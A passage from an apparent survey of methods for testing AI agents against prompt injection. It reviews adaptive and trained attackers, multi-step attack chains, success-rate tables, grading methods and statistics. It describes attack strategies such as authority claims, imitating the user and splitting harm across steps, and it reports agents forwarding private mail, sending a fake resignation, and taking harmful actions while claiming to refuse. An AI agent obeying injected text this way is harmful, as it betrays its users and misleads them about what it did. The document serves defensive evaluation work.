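Jin and colleagues limit MobileProbe to 15 live trials per case, and each trial is a long task for the phone agent, so MobileProbe does as much as it can without running the agent.

A language model writes the first candidates by combining five kinds of persuasion, such as urgency or a claim of authority, with four styles of presentation, such as a chat message or a system notice. The software skips combinations that would look odd on the chosen page. For example, a fake dialog box never uses the chat style, so 15 of the 20 combinations remain. This variety is meant to keep the search from settling too early on one mediocre approach. The model also receives examples of attacks that worked on similar apps and tasks.

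Next comes a cheap filter. One model scores whether the text makes sense on that page, and another scores whether the finished image looks genuine. MobileProbe discards weak candidates and tries the rest on the agent. It then ranks them by

f = 0.7r + 0.3 × (s₁ + s₂)/2

where r is the grade from the live trial and s₁ and s₂ are the filter's two scores. Suppose all three run from 0 to 1. A payload that the agent partly followed (r = 0.67) and that fits the page moderately well (0.6 on both scores) gets 0.65. One that fits the page very well (0.9) but that the agent ignored gets 0.27.

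MobileProbe keeps the three best candidates and has the language model rewrite each one twice. For this, the model receives the screenshot, the agent's trajectory, the grade and suggestions for improvement. Each round produces up to six new candidates, so 15 trials allow only a few rounds.

Jin and colleagues compared MobileProbe with four other ways of writing the payload, all using the pages that MobileProbe chose. PAIR is an older method in which one model attacks, another judges the result, and the attacker tries again. Genesis evolves a population of attacks on web agents. Both had to be adapted to phones and had the same budget of 15 trials.

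| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with helper model | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template from an existing benchmark | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| One draft by a language model | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Genesis, adapted | 40.6% | 39.0% | 61.4% |
| PAIR, adapted | 56.6% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

The templates also make comparisons between agents misleading. They make GUI-Owl look five times as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but MobileProbe succeeds equally often against both. Jin and colleagues attribute the templates' poor results mainly to a mismatch with the new apps. Gemini's low rate therefore shows that it ignores text that doesn't fit the app, which is much weaker safety than resisting a determined attacker.

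MobileProbe's attacks were also harder for a user to notice. On tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro could complete without an attack, it still completed the user's task in 68.1% of MobileProbe's successful attacks, compared with 47.3% of PAIR's, excluding attacks meant to stop the task. Ten people rated 20 of the successful payloads from 1 to 5. They rated the appearance of planted text 4.3 and of dialog boxes 4.7, but rated the plausibility of the requested actions only 3.2 and 3.4.

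#### Which parts of the loop matter

Jin and colleagues then removed one part of MobileProbe at a time, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target.

| Version | Attack success | Average live trials |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.1% | 7.9 |
| Without graded feedback | 76.3% | 11.4 |
| Without the cheap filter | 63.9% | 12.8 |
| Without refinement | 28.5% | not applicable |

Refinement makes by far the largest difference. The filter adds 21 points, even though it cannot improve a payload, because trials are few and skipping hopeless candidates leaves more of them for promising revisions.

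This comparison does not fully separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of extra attempts. The version without refinement probably also had fewer attempts, and extra attempts help even an attacker that learns nothing. If each fresh draft had an independent 8% chance of success, the rate for a single draft against Gemini, at least one of 15 drafts would succeed in 71% of cases (1 − 0.92¹⁵). The real figure would be lower, because some cases resist almost any wording. Giving the attacker 15 unrelated drafts would show how much of the gain comes from revision.

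The 83 cases are also not fully independent, because MobileProbe stores its successful attacks and uses them as examples in later cases. An agent may therefore look slightly more vulnerable at the end of the test than at the beginning.

### What a fixed attack misses

IterInject shows how far a fixed attack can understate the risk. Chen and colleagues ran 248 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark on each of four models, for 992 in total. They began with the benchmark's plain instruction, wrapped it in one of ten disguises and revised the result up to ten times. If one disguise failed, the software tried the next.

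| Model | Successes with the benchmark's wording | Successes after the search |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1 of 248 | 86 of 248 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5 of 248 | 150 of 248 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 of 248 | 162 of 248 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 of 248 | 237 of 248 |
| All four | 19 of 992 (2%) | 635 of 992 (64%) |

With the original wording, all four models look almost immune, with little difference between them. After the search, nearly three times as many attacks succeed against DeepSeek as against GLM.

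The total of 635 is probably somewhat too high, because in the data-theft cases it appears to include runs in which the agent retrieved the private data but never sent it to the attacker. The published rates for completed attacks imply about 577 successes, or 58%. By that measure, the original wording succeeded in 22 cases, so the conclusion hardly changes.

#### Disguise and revision

Much of the increase comes from the disguises themselves. Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen3.5-27B:

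| Version | Direct harm | Completed data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0% | 6.3% |
| Revision only | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Disguise only | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Disguise and revision | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Same, with the full history of attempts | 69.2% | 60.2% |

Disguise and revision work much better together than either alone. Giving the attacker its full history barely helps with direct harm, but it nearly doubles the rate of completed data theft. A theft takes two steps, so a record of which earlier drafts achieved the first step is useful.

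In the full system, Qwen's data-theft successes came at version 1.23 on average, where version 1 is the first disguised draft. Most of these attacks therefore succeeded with the first draft of a disguise.

The gain was much smaller on AgentDojo, where the total rose from 443 to 633 successes in 2,040 cases, or from 22% to 31%. Many of AgentDojo's starting attacks already used a disguise, which left less room for improvement. The attacker was also a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a limit of seven iterations. Either difference could explain the smaller gain, so other searches may not match the 30-fold increase in success rate on InjecAgent.

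Defences reduced the benefit further. With DeepSeek as the target and markers around all outside text, the improved attacks succeeded in 18.8% of cases and the original ones in 15.3%. A filter on the agent's tools held both to 0.4%. Chen and colleagues seem to have developed the improved attacks against the undefended agent, so an attacker who developed them with the defence switched on might do better.

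They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on nine attacker goals. The plain instruction achieved one goal, and the full search, which tried 39 disguises on each goal, achieved five. The search did not fully achieve any of the three goals that required a lasting change to files. The result is weak evidence about Anthropic's models because the agent ran on MiniMax-M2.1. The testers had also set the agent to approve every tool call automatically.

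#### What revision may change inside the model

Chen and colleagues studied the attention weights in Qwen3.5-27B to see why revised payloads work better. These weights determine how much each earlier piece of text affects the model's next output. Revised payloads received more attention in layers 31 to 47 of the model's 64. Blocking attention to the payload in those layers reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 of 28 when it was blocked in earlier layers.

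This suggests that revision works partly by making the payload harder for the model to overlook. The evidence for those layers is weak, though, because a difference of five cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20, Fisher's exact test).

### Training an attacker

The searches above repeat most of their work for every new case. A tester can instead train the attacker model on many cases so that its first draft for a new case is already strong.

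The usual method is reinforcement learning, often a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes several payloads for one case, and the tester runs the target agent on each. A payload with reward r then gets the advantage

A = (r − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes payloads with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 6 of 24 payloads succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 24 fail, there is no difference to learn from. It is therefore hard to train an attacker from scratch against a very resistant agent.

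#### Wording first, then place

Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to attack GPT-4o, which obeys injected instructions fairly often. They first showed the attacker examples built from a standard template. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the attacker improved its wording while a fixed ranking of surfaces determined where each payload went. In the second stage, it also learned to choose where to put the payload.

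Its reward was

r = V(1 + λ₁S + λ₂SU + λ₃J)

V is 1 if the attacker's output has the required format and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the attack succeeds, U is the agent's score on the user's task, and J is another model's rating of the wording. The λ terms are adjustable weights. The product SU gives extra credit for an attack that succeeds without disrupting the user's task.

The table shows success rates against GPT-4o for attackers trained without the wording score (λ₃ = 0) and tested on goals and tasks not used in training.

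| Attack | New goals | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Template, place from the ranking | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Trained wording, place from the ranking | 62.7% | 81.8% |
| Trained wording, attacker chooses the place | 37.0% | 75.7% |
| Both stages of training, attacker chooses the place | 59.1% | 80.3% |

Better wording helped far more with new goals than with new tasks, where the template already worked well if it was injected in a good place. After the second stage, the attacker was much better at choosing where to inject attacks for new goals, but it still did no better than the simple ranking.

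Training can also go wrong. The two-stage attacker's success rate on new tasks was 78.3% with the weight on J at 0.3, 23.4% at 0.5 and 83.3% at 1. A smooth effect of the weight would not produce that pattern, so a tester who trains only one attacker could get a very misleading result.

#### Transfer to a stronger agent

Guo and colleagues then used the two-stage attacker on GPT-5.4 without further training. The attacker succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases. Three template attacks never succeeded, even in the places the trained attacker had chosen. The agent received the payload in every case, so the difference comes from the wording. GPT-5.4 scored 88.9% on its users' tasks both with the trained attack and with no attack.

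With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for the trained attacker's success rate runs from 19% to 51%. Even the low end is far above the 0.3% of fixed payloads that GPT-5.4 followed in the tool-use tests described earlier. An agent can therefore look almost immune to a standard attack and still be vulnerable to one developed against a weaker model.

In the published example that worked on GPT-5.4, the payload imitates a message from the user and repeats the user's real task along with the attacker's goal. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that commands work more often when the model represents them as the user's words. The attacker model can repeat the task because it receives the user's request before it writes the payload, but a stranger would rarely know that request.

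#### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI trains its attackers and also has them search for an attack in each case. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and test the draft several times before submitting a final version. GPT-Red, OpenAI's later attacker, works in a similar way.

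One attack it found used a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI says the attacker can cause harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. The company used the attacks to train a new version of the agent and to improve the safeguards around it.

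OpenAI's attacker can see the browser agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. OpenAI considers this advantage useful because it wants to find weaknesses before outsiders do. But the attacker's success rate, which OpenAI did not publish, would not directly estimate what outsiders can achieve. Any such rate should count the simulated runs as part of the attack budget, since what looks like a first attempt may follow many simulated ones.

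### Attacks in several steps

An attacker can also spread an attack over several steps so that each one looks fairly harmless. Each step may also reveal something useful for the next. Two recent systems automate this in different ways.

#### DREAM

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of 1,986 small attacks across 349 simulated environments. Some gather information, some change the environment to prepare for a later attack, and some cause the final harm. Each is a prompt with blanks for details such as a customer number or a password.

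After each step, a language model extracts new details from the agent's reply and adds them to a shared record. The attacker then picks a next attack whose blanks it can fill from that record, so it can use a customer number from one system in another. If a line of attack fails, the attacker can go back and try a different one. A successful step receives a score based on its past success rate and impact, and a failed step receives a fixed penalty.

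Unlike MobileProbe and IterInject, this attacker adapts within a single episode. However, it sends prompts to the agent and reads the replies, so it is more like a hostile user than a stranger who sends a malicious calendar invitation.

Lu and colleagues tested 12 agents and report that over 68% of the long attack chains got past the agents' defences. Five-step chains across five environments exposed 4.8 times the severity found with static, single-step baselines.

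The reason they give is that many safety checks look at one message at a time. They express this as

ρ = I/T

where I is the amount of information needed to convey the harmful goal, T is the number of steps and ρ is the amount revealed per step. If a goal needs 10 units and a filter reacts to anything above 3, a single message is caught, but five messages with 2 units each get through. This is an idealised picture, since a real attack cannot always be divided evenly and the last step may have to be openly harmful.

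The factor of 4.8 is also hard to interpret. DREAM scores a chain by adding up the scores of its steps, with later steps counting somewhat less. If the severity figure uses this sum, five equally serious successes would score nearly five times as much as one, even though no single step was worse. The static attacks also have only one step and cannot adapt, so the comparison does not separate the effect of adding steps from the effect of adapting.

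#### Conartist

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication of which of these matters more. Its attacks are indirect injections that make each harmful step look like part of the user's task, and the attacker revises them in response to the agent's behaviour, including its safety checks. The main benchmark has 576 cases on OpenClaw, with 80 user tasks in areas such as email, databases and travel. Every method had up to three attempts per case.

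| Attack | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed sequence written by hand | 3.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| StepJack, an automated multi-step attack | 8.5% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| MUZZLE, adapted from web agents | 17.7% | 11.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Conartist | 32.1% | 22.9% | 21.4% | 17.2% |

Splitting an attack into steps helped only a little when the sequence was fixed. MUZZLE and Conartist, which revise their attacks in response to the agent's behaviour, did better on all four models. Adaptation therefore seems to matter more than the number of steps, although the methods also differ in other ways.

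Conartist rarely interfered with the user's work, and the agents still completed 86.6% to 92.2% of the users' tasks. In a separate set of 24 cases where agents operated a Reddit-style forum through the screen, Conartist succeeded in 16 (66.7%) and MUZZLE in nine (37.5%).

Rong and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the part that adapts the attack's false premises, the success rate on Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 32.1% to 1.9%. This drop probably exaggerates that part's importance. The fixed sequence written by hand succeeded 3.0% of the time, so the reduced system may have done worse because it no longer worked properly.

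Conartist's most important limitation is that it works much less well when the attacker does not know the user's task. Rong and colleagues took strategies from the first experiment and reused them after changing the goal of each task. Only 3.7% of attacks succeeded, and 2.8% when they assigned tasks at random. The attacker also received no feedback in these tests, so the fairest comparison is with Conartist's first attempts in the main experiment, 15.6% of which succeeded. Conartist seems to succeed mostly by fitting the attack to a known task, which an insider could do much more easily than a stranger.

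### Many successes, few techniques

An attacker that learns from success can get more reward by rewording a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, than by looking for a new one. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore exploit only a few weaknesses.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security news article, reports on this problem and covers the *PIPETTE* paper by He and colleagues. *PIPETTE* compared two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 cases from AgentDyn. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.8% of cases and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.4% and collected 4,282.

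He and colleagues then used each collection to train the target model to resist attacks. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and separately supervised training, which taught the model to repeat the actions it took when there was no attack. They repeated everything with Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested each trained model on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The table gives the number of cases in which the most successful of the three worked.

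| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The model trained on PISmith's attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons, including the headline result of 47.5% against 27.5%. This shows that a larger collection of attacks does not guarantee a safer agent, but it is not good evidence that larger collections generally do harm. The two Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so only the Qwen comparisons test size, and they had opposite results. The headline gap is also only eight cases, which could be chance (p is about 0.1 by Fisher's exact test).

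Some of Qwen's apparent resistance after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks may come from being less capable, which could also help explain the gap. It completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 60.8% after training on PISmith's. The 40 test cases were also difficult because, as Zorz notes, the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

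#### Measuring variety

Both attackers already had a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it responded to differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues measure variety by technique instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The software turns each description into a list of numbers, x, and looks for a small dictionary of techniques, D, such that

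x ≈ Dγ

where γ is mostly zeros. Each description is then roughly a combination of a few techniques. For a new attack, another model rates from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explains it.

If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, its dictionary should become better at explaining unseen attacks. With Qwen as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. This supports the idea that the attackers were reusing the same techniques, though the test used only one family of unseen attacks and relied on a language model's ratings.

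PIPETTE's own attacker earns a bonus for new techniques:

bonus = S(1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is how well the current dictionary explains it. A successful attack that uses a familiar technique (E = 0.9) earns 0.1, while one that uses a mostly new technique (E = 0.2) earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The software rebuilds the dictionary regularly, so a new technique stops earning much once the attacker has used it a few times. With this bonus, the score on unseen attacks reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama.

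Agents trained with the complete PIPETTE system resisted most attacks. Even attackers that revised their payloads about 250 times per case succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested this way. Qwen also completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training (65.0%, up from 61.9%). But PIPETTE changes the training method as well as the attacks, so these results can't be attributed to greater attack variety alone.

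Repetition can also affect tests that involve no training. IterInject starts with the disguises that have worked best so far. On AgentDojo, two of its ten disguises account for 93 of the 190 successes that came after the starting attack. Those two may not be better than the others, because the search stops at the first success and disguises further down the list get fewer chances. This does not matter much if the tester only wants to know whether some attack works in each case. A tester who wants to count an agent's different weaknesses has to keep searching after the first success and group the successful attacks by technique.

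## Judging what the agent did

An attack success rate depends on how the tester judges success. After attacking the mailbox assistant with the poisoned invitation, the tester can check the sandbox for a forwarded message, search the agent's tool calls for the outside address, or have a language model read the trajectory and decide whether the attack succeeded. Each method produces different errors. If the attack did no harm, the tester still has to find out whether the agent refused, overlooked the payload, or tried to obey and failed.

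### Checking the final state

In ToolHazard, Mou and colleagues have a language model split each goal into conditions and write a small check function for each one. The mailbox attack might have two conditions: the sent folder contains a message to the outside address, and that message includes text from the user's private mail. Each function fₖ reads the final state S of the sandbox and returns 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With K conditions,

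score = (f₁(S) + f₂(S) + … + f_K(S)) / K

If the assistant sent the outsider an empty message, the attack would score 0.5. The user's task has its own conditions and gets its own score.

The agent can reach the goal by any route, because the functions check only the final state. The language model finishes writing the functions before the test begins, so the same final state always gets the same score. Writing them costs about 1.5 cents per user scenario.

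A generated function can still be wrong. Three master's students checked the functions against their own judgement on one trajectory per task, and agreement exceeded 95%. An error rate of a few percent is small compared with the 59.1% success rate of one attack against GPT-5, but it could exceed the entire 1.2% success rate of another.

Mou and colleagues calculate their success rates from these pass rates, so a rate of 50% could mean that half the attacks worked completely or that every attack got halfway. An attack that gets only halfway, such as an unfinished theft, may do no harm. On their DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it fully achieves its goal.

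Checking only the final state can also miss something the agent did and then undid. In one of the attacks Guo and colleagues use, the attacker wants the agent to forward a security code and then delete the sent email. A verifier that looked only in the sent folder would find nothing, so the sandbox needs a log of outgoing mail that the agent can't edit. Another solution is to design the attack so that the harmful act leaves a trace. *AgentSpy* (2026) tests monitoring software for coding agents with attacks in which running the hostile script creates a particular file.

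### Searching for a string

Rashidi searches for the attacker's target, such as an email address, in calls to six "action tools". This check takes little compute and is repeatable, but the string can appear for innocent reasons. Web search is one of the six tools, so an agent that looked up the suspicious address to see who owned it would count as hijacked. An agent that emailed its user a warning quoting the address would also count as hijacked.

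Rashidi ran all 20 tasks without a payload and got no false alarms. That check is useful, but it could not have caught either of these mistakes, because without the payload the agent never sees the address and has no reason to look it up or warn anyone about it.

String matching can also miss successful attacks. In one of Rashidi's tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old drafts, and the payload asks it to delete an executive's emails. The tool for deleting email is not among the six on the list, so an agent that used it to obey the payload would count as having resisted. No attack was recorded as succeeding in this task at any depth. This omission can't explain the result for the first tool, where the agent called no tools, but it could have hidden a success later on.

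### Asking a language model

A language model can judge outcomes that are hard to express as code, but it often works from partial evidence. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human annotators on 120 ordinary computer tasks. Hard-coded verifiers matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge matched it on 95. The verifiers read the application's actual state, while the judge looked at screenshots of the steps that seemed important, so it could miss text outside the visible part of a terminal window.

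Judges can also be far too strict. *PROBE* (2026) checks whether tool-using agents follow written policies. Its judge flagged violations in 159 of 207 instances, while two human annotators, both authors of the paper, found them in 42. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four real violations.

Such errors inflate the measured violation rate and can also hide large differences between agents. This judge caught 90% of real violations but also flagged 73% of the innocent instances. If those error rates stayed the same, an agent that broke the rules 20% of the time would be flagged 77% of the time, and an agent that broke them 1% of the time would be flagged 73% of the time.

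Other judges have done much better. In *ASPI* (2026), which studies injections against agents that ask their users for clarification, two judge models and three human raters labelled 200 examples. When the labels were merged into two categories, full compliance and anything less, human-model agreement in one of the more ambiguous conditions was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Agreement among the humans was 0.80. The contrast with *PROBE* may come from what the judges were asked, since it is easier to tell whether an agent carried out a specific instruction than whether it broke a general policy.

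A judge can get even simple questions wrong when the agent's words contradict its actions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives an example in French, in which the model said it could not reveal the system's password but gave the password in the same answer. The judge accepted the refusal and marked the attack as unsuccessful.

A judge that reads the agent's trajectory also reads the attack payload, which could influence its verdict. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, adding single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, to accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Using a panel of judges helps only to a limited extent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. The review cites a finding that nine leading models carried about as much information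 as two independent votes.

A sensible compromise is to use code first and a judge only for unclear cases. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) does this for phone agents. When the final state is ambiguous, its judge classifies the run as partial compliance, stalling or a failed run. A human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had taken in the payload before it stopped.

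### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

Jin and colleagues guide their search with a four-level scale: ignored, detected and refused, partly followed, and fully followed. Only the last level counts as a successful attack, so the success rate doesn't distinguish attacks the agent partly followed from those it ignored or refused.

As noted earlier, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 ignored most of the failed payloads that they read in tool-use tasks. Guo and colleagues also counted how often each agent tried to obey and failed:

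| Response to a failed payload | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 81.3% | 66.8% |
| Explicitly refused | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Tried to obey and failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o tried to obey the attacker more often than it succeeded. It completed the attacker's goal for 43.6% of the payloads it read in these tasks. If 18.0% of the remaining 56.4% were failed attempts, it tried to obey about 54% of the payloads. GPT-5.4 completed the goal for 0.3% and had no failed attempts.

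An ignored payload is harder to interpret. Rashidi distinguishes "principled rejection", in which safety training leads the agent to decline, from "incidental bypass", in which the instruction doesn't fit what the agent is doing. As an example of principled rejection, Rashidi describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 read an injected instruction to change someone's permissions, then replied that its audit was complete and no action was needed. But Haiku never mentioned the instruction, so its reply fits incidental bypass just as well.

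The difference matters because an agent that ignored a payload only because it seemed irrelevant might obey one that fits the task better. An agent that doesn't report an attack also leaves the user unaware of it. In the mailbox example, the poisoned invitation then stays in the calendar for the next agent to read.

### Acting first and refusing afterwards

A refusal doesn't always mean the agent did nothing. Chen and colleagues often saw agents make harmful tool calls and then refuse the request. This happened with GPT models in OpenAI's Agents SDK and with Gemini 3 Pro in Google's ADK, two software kits for building agents. If the mailbox assistant did this, it would forward the private mail and then tell the user it could not share private information.

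Chen and colleagues suspect that batching is the cause. These kits tend to send several tool calls at once, so the model may not be able to consider the result of one call before making the next. Claude Code and OpenClaw make calls one at a time, which allows the model to do this. The explanation is plausible, but the frameworks also differ in other ways. Running the same model and kit with batching on and off would test it directly.

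Even without injected content, a model can also refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, some in ordinary chat and some with tools available. In the worst case, the model made an unsafe tool call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The internal signal associated with refusal was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models. Restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, so a weak refusal signal is at most part of the explanation.

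*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same mismatch between words and actions in open models given plainly harmful requests. Training three of them to refuse in text reduced their harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points. This was a pilot with one training run per model, and the same training method did not work cleanly on every model.

A single label can't describe a run in which the agent both obeys and refuses. On Jin and colleagues' scale, such a run would fit both the second and fourth grades. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by recording what the agent did separately from what it told the user, and by counting the attack as successful whenever the harm occurred.

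### Willing but unable

An agent that tries to carry out an attack but fails causes no harm today, though it may after an upgrade. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as such an agent because it went along with most attacks but often could not finish them. It completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks. Indirect attacks on it succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for GPT-5.2 in the same kit.

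Its results in individual domains show that this is hard to correct for. In office workflows, GPT-OSS-120B completed 56.8% of users' tasks and 7.2% of attackers' goals. In the medical domain, it completed 35.8% of users' tasks and 62.1% of attackers' goals. An attacker's goal can be much easier or harder than the user's task, so the agent's general competence is a poor predictor of whether it could have carried out a particular attack.

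A better control is to give the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request, as *Evolution Under Fire* does. This works only if the agent complies. When Chen and colleagues gave agents malicious goals directly, almost all the agents refused, which shows that the goals are recognisably harmful but not whether the agents could achieve them. For such goals, a tester could use a harmless request with the same steps, such as forwarding the same email to the user's own second address.

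Jin and colleagues supplement the verifier with a language model that reads the trajectory, to catch runs where the agent followed the payload but wasn't capable enough to reach the final state. This better measures the agent's willingness to follow the payload. But if those runs count as successes, the success rate no longer measures only completed harm, so it would be clearer to report attempts and completed attacks separately.

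#### Attacks on tasks the agent fails anyway

Jin and colleagues calculate a separate attack success rate for tasks that the agent fails even without an attack, to see whether MobileProbe's attacks work regardless of the agent's competence. The last column below is calculated from their published percentages.

| Agent | All cases | Tasks it fails without an attack | Tasks it completes without an attack |
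|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 90.3% | 81% |
| Gemini with helper model | 86.3% | 97.2% | 78% |
| GUI-Owl | 85.1% | 87.4% | 79% |

Attacks worked somewhat better on tasks the agents could not do. Jin and colleagues suggest that an agent is less certain of its reasoning on a hard task and so easier to influence.

Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since an attack meant to stop the user's task can be scored as a success when the agent would have failed anyway. But these automatic successes would raise the rate for every attack method, and single drafts by a language model succeeded on only 9.7% of the tasks that Gemini fails. Automatic successes can account for at most about a tenth of those cases, so most of the 90.3% must come from agents that followed the attack.

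The limit of a tenth is still large enough to explain the gap between 81% and 90.3%. Results from another method, the adapted version of Genesis, also cast doubt on the idea that struggling agents are more suggestible. It succeeded on 15.9% of the tasks that Gemini fails and, by the same calculation, on 61% of the tasks that Gemini completes.

#### Attacks that leave the user's task intact

A user is less likely to notice an attack if the agent also finishes the job. Jin and colleagues measure this with the "stealth hijacking rate":

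stealth rate = P(user's task completed | attack succeeded, and the agent completes the task without an attack)

MobileProbe leaves out attacks meant to stop the task. Its rate was 68.1% for Gemini, as given earlier, 65.4% for Gemini with the helper model, and 46.4% for GUI-Owl. The paper predicts that such attacks will become harder to notice as agents become more capable.

Counting only tasks that the agent can complete keeps most of its ordinary failures out of the calculation, but not all, because an agent that completed a task once may fail it the next time even without an attack. This inconsistency could explain some of GUI-Owl's lower rate. A second set of runs without attacks would show how often each agent repeats its successes.

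The stealth rate also counts only successful attacks, so it can be based on very few cases when a method rarely works. For attacks that a language model wrote in a single draft, the rate was 0%, 33.3% and 0% on the three agents, which is weak evidence of how noticeable those attacks are.

### Control runs, repeats and intervals

Clean runs show what the agent does without an attack. In ToolHazard, GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of its users' tasks in clean runs, but only 41.3% under an attack that imitates earlier turns of a conversation, so the attack did a lot of damage even when it didn't achieve the attacker's goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate barely changed, from 82.8% to 82.7%.

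Runs without an attack show whether the supposed harm ever happens by itself. *AgentSpy* ran each of its five tasks five times with a hostile instruction and five times without. The agent carried out the hostile behaviour in 18 of the 25 attacked runs and in none of the clean ones.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same test can turn out differently each time. Rashidi set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Even so, in one task the agent called no tools in the first run and three in another. Repeats do not replace a variety of tasks, however. If each case runs m times and the results of those runs have correlation ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

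n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Jin and colleagues' 83 cases, run three times each, give 249 runs. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 125. The true number is probably lower still, because the 83 cases come from only 65 different tasks.

#### What zero successes can show

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, which Rashidi and Guo and colleagues both use, works well for small samples and for rates near zero. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n, its limits are

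[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 20 runs, that is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%.

| Runs, with no successes | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 11 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 73 | 5.0% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 20 of Rashidi's attacks through the first tool, which is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 16.1%. In nine of those runs, it called no tools, so it never read the payload. Only the other 11 runs tested whether it resists payloads it has read, and their results are consistent with it obeying up to a quarter of such payloads.

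#### Comparing two conditions

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one attack works better than another. Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini the same 20 tasks with payloads in four styles. Payloads that assigned the agent a new role succeeded 15 times, those that claimed authority 12 times, those that appealed to the user's benefit 11 times, and plain instructions five times. The difference between claiming authority and plain instructions has a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Rashidi estimates that about 28 runs per style would be enough to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time.

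A result just above 0.05 doesn't show that wording makes no difference. Rashidi also tested each style only against authority, but reports that the whole range, from 25% to 75%, is not statistically significant. Comparing the two extremes directly, 15 of 20 against 5 of 20, gives p = 0.004 by the same test (Fisher's exact). A strict correction for the six possible pairs of styles raises p to about 0.02, so the study provides evidence that the style of a payload matters.

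## Locating the safety and robustness boundaries

An attack success rate describes an agent under one set of test conditions. The mailbox assistant might forward private mail in 1% of episodes when a stranger can send one invitation, and in 30% when the stranger can send fifty. Anyone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know how many invitations make the risk too high.

### Defining the boundaries

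A test condition can be written as

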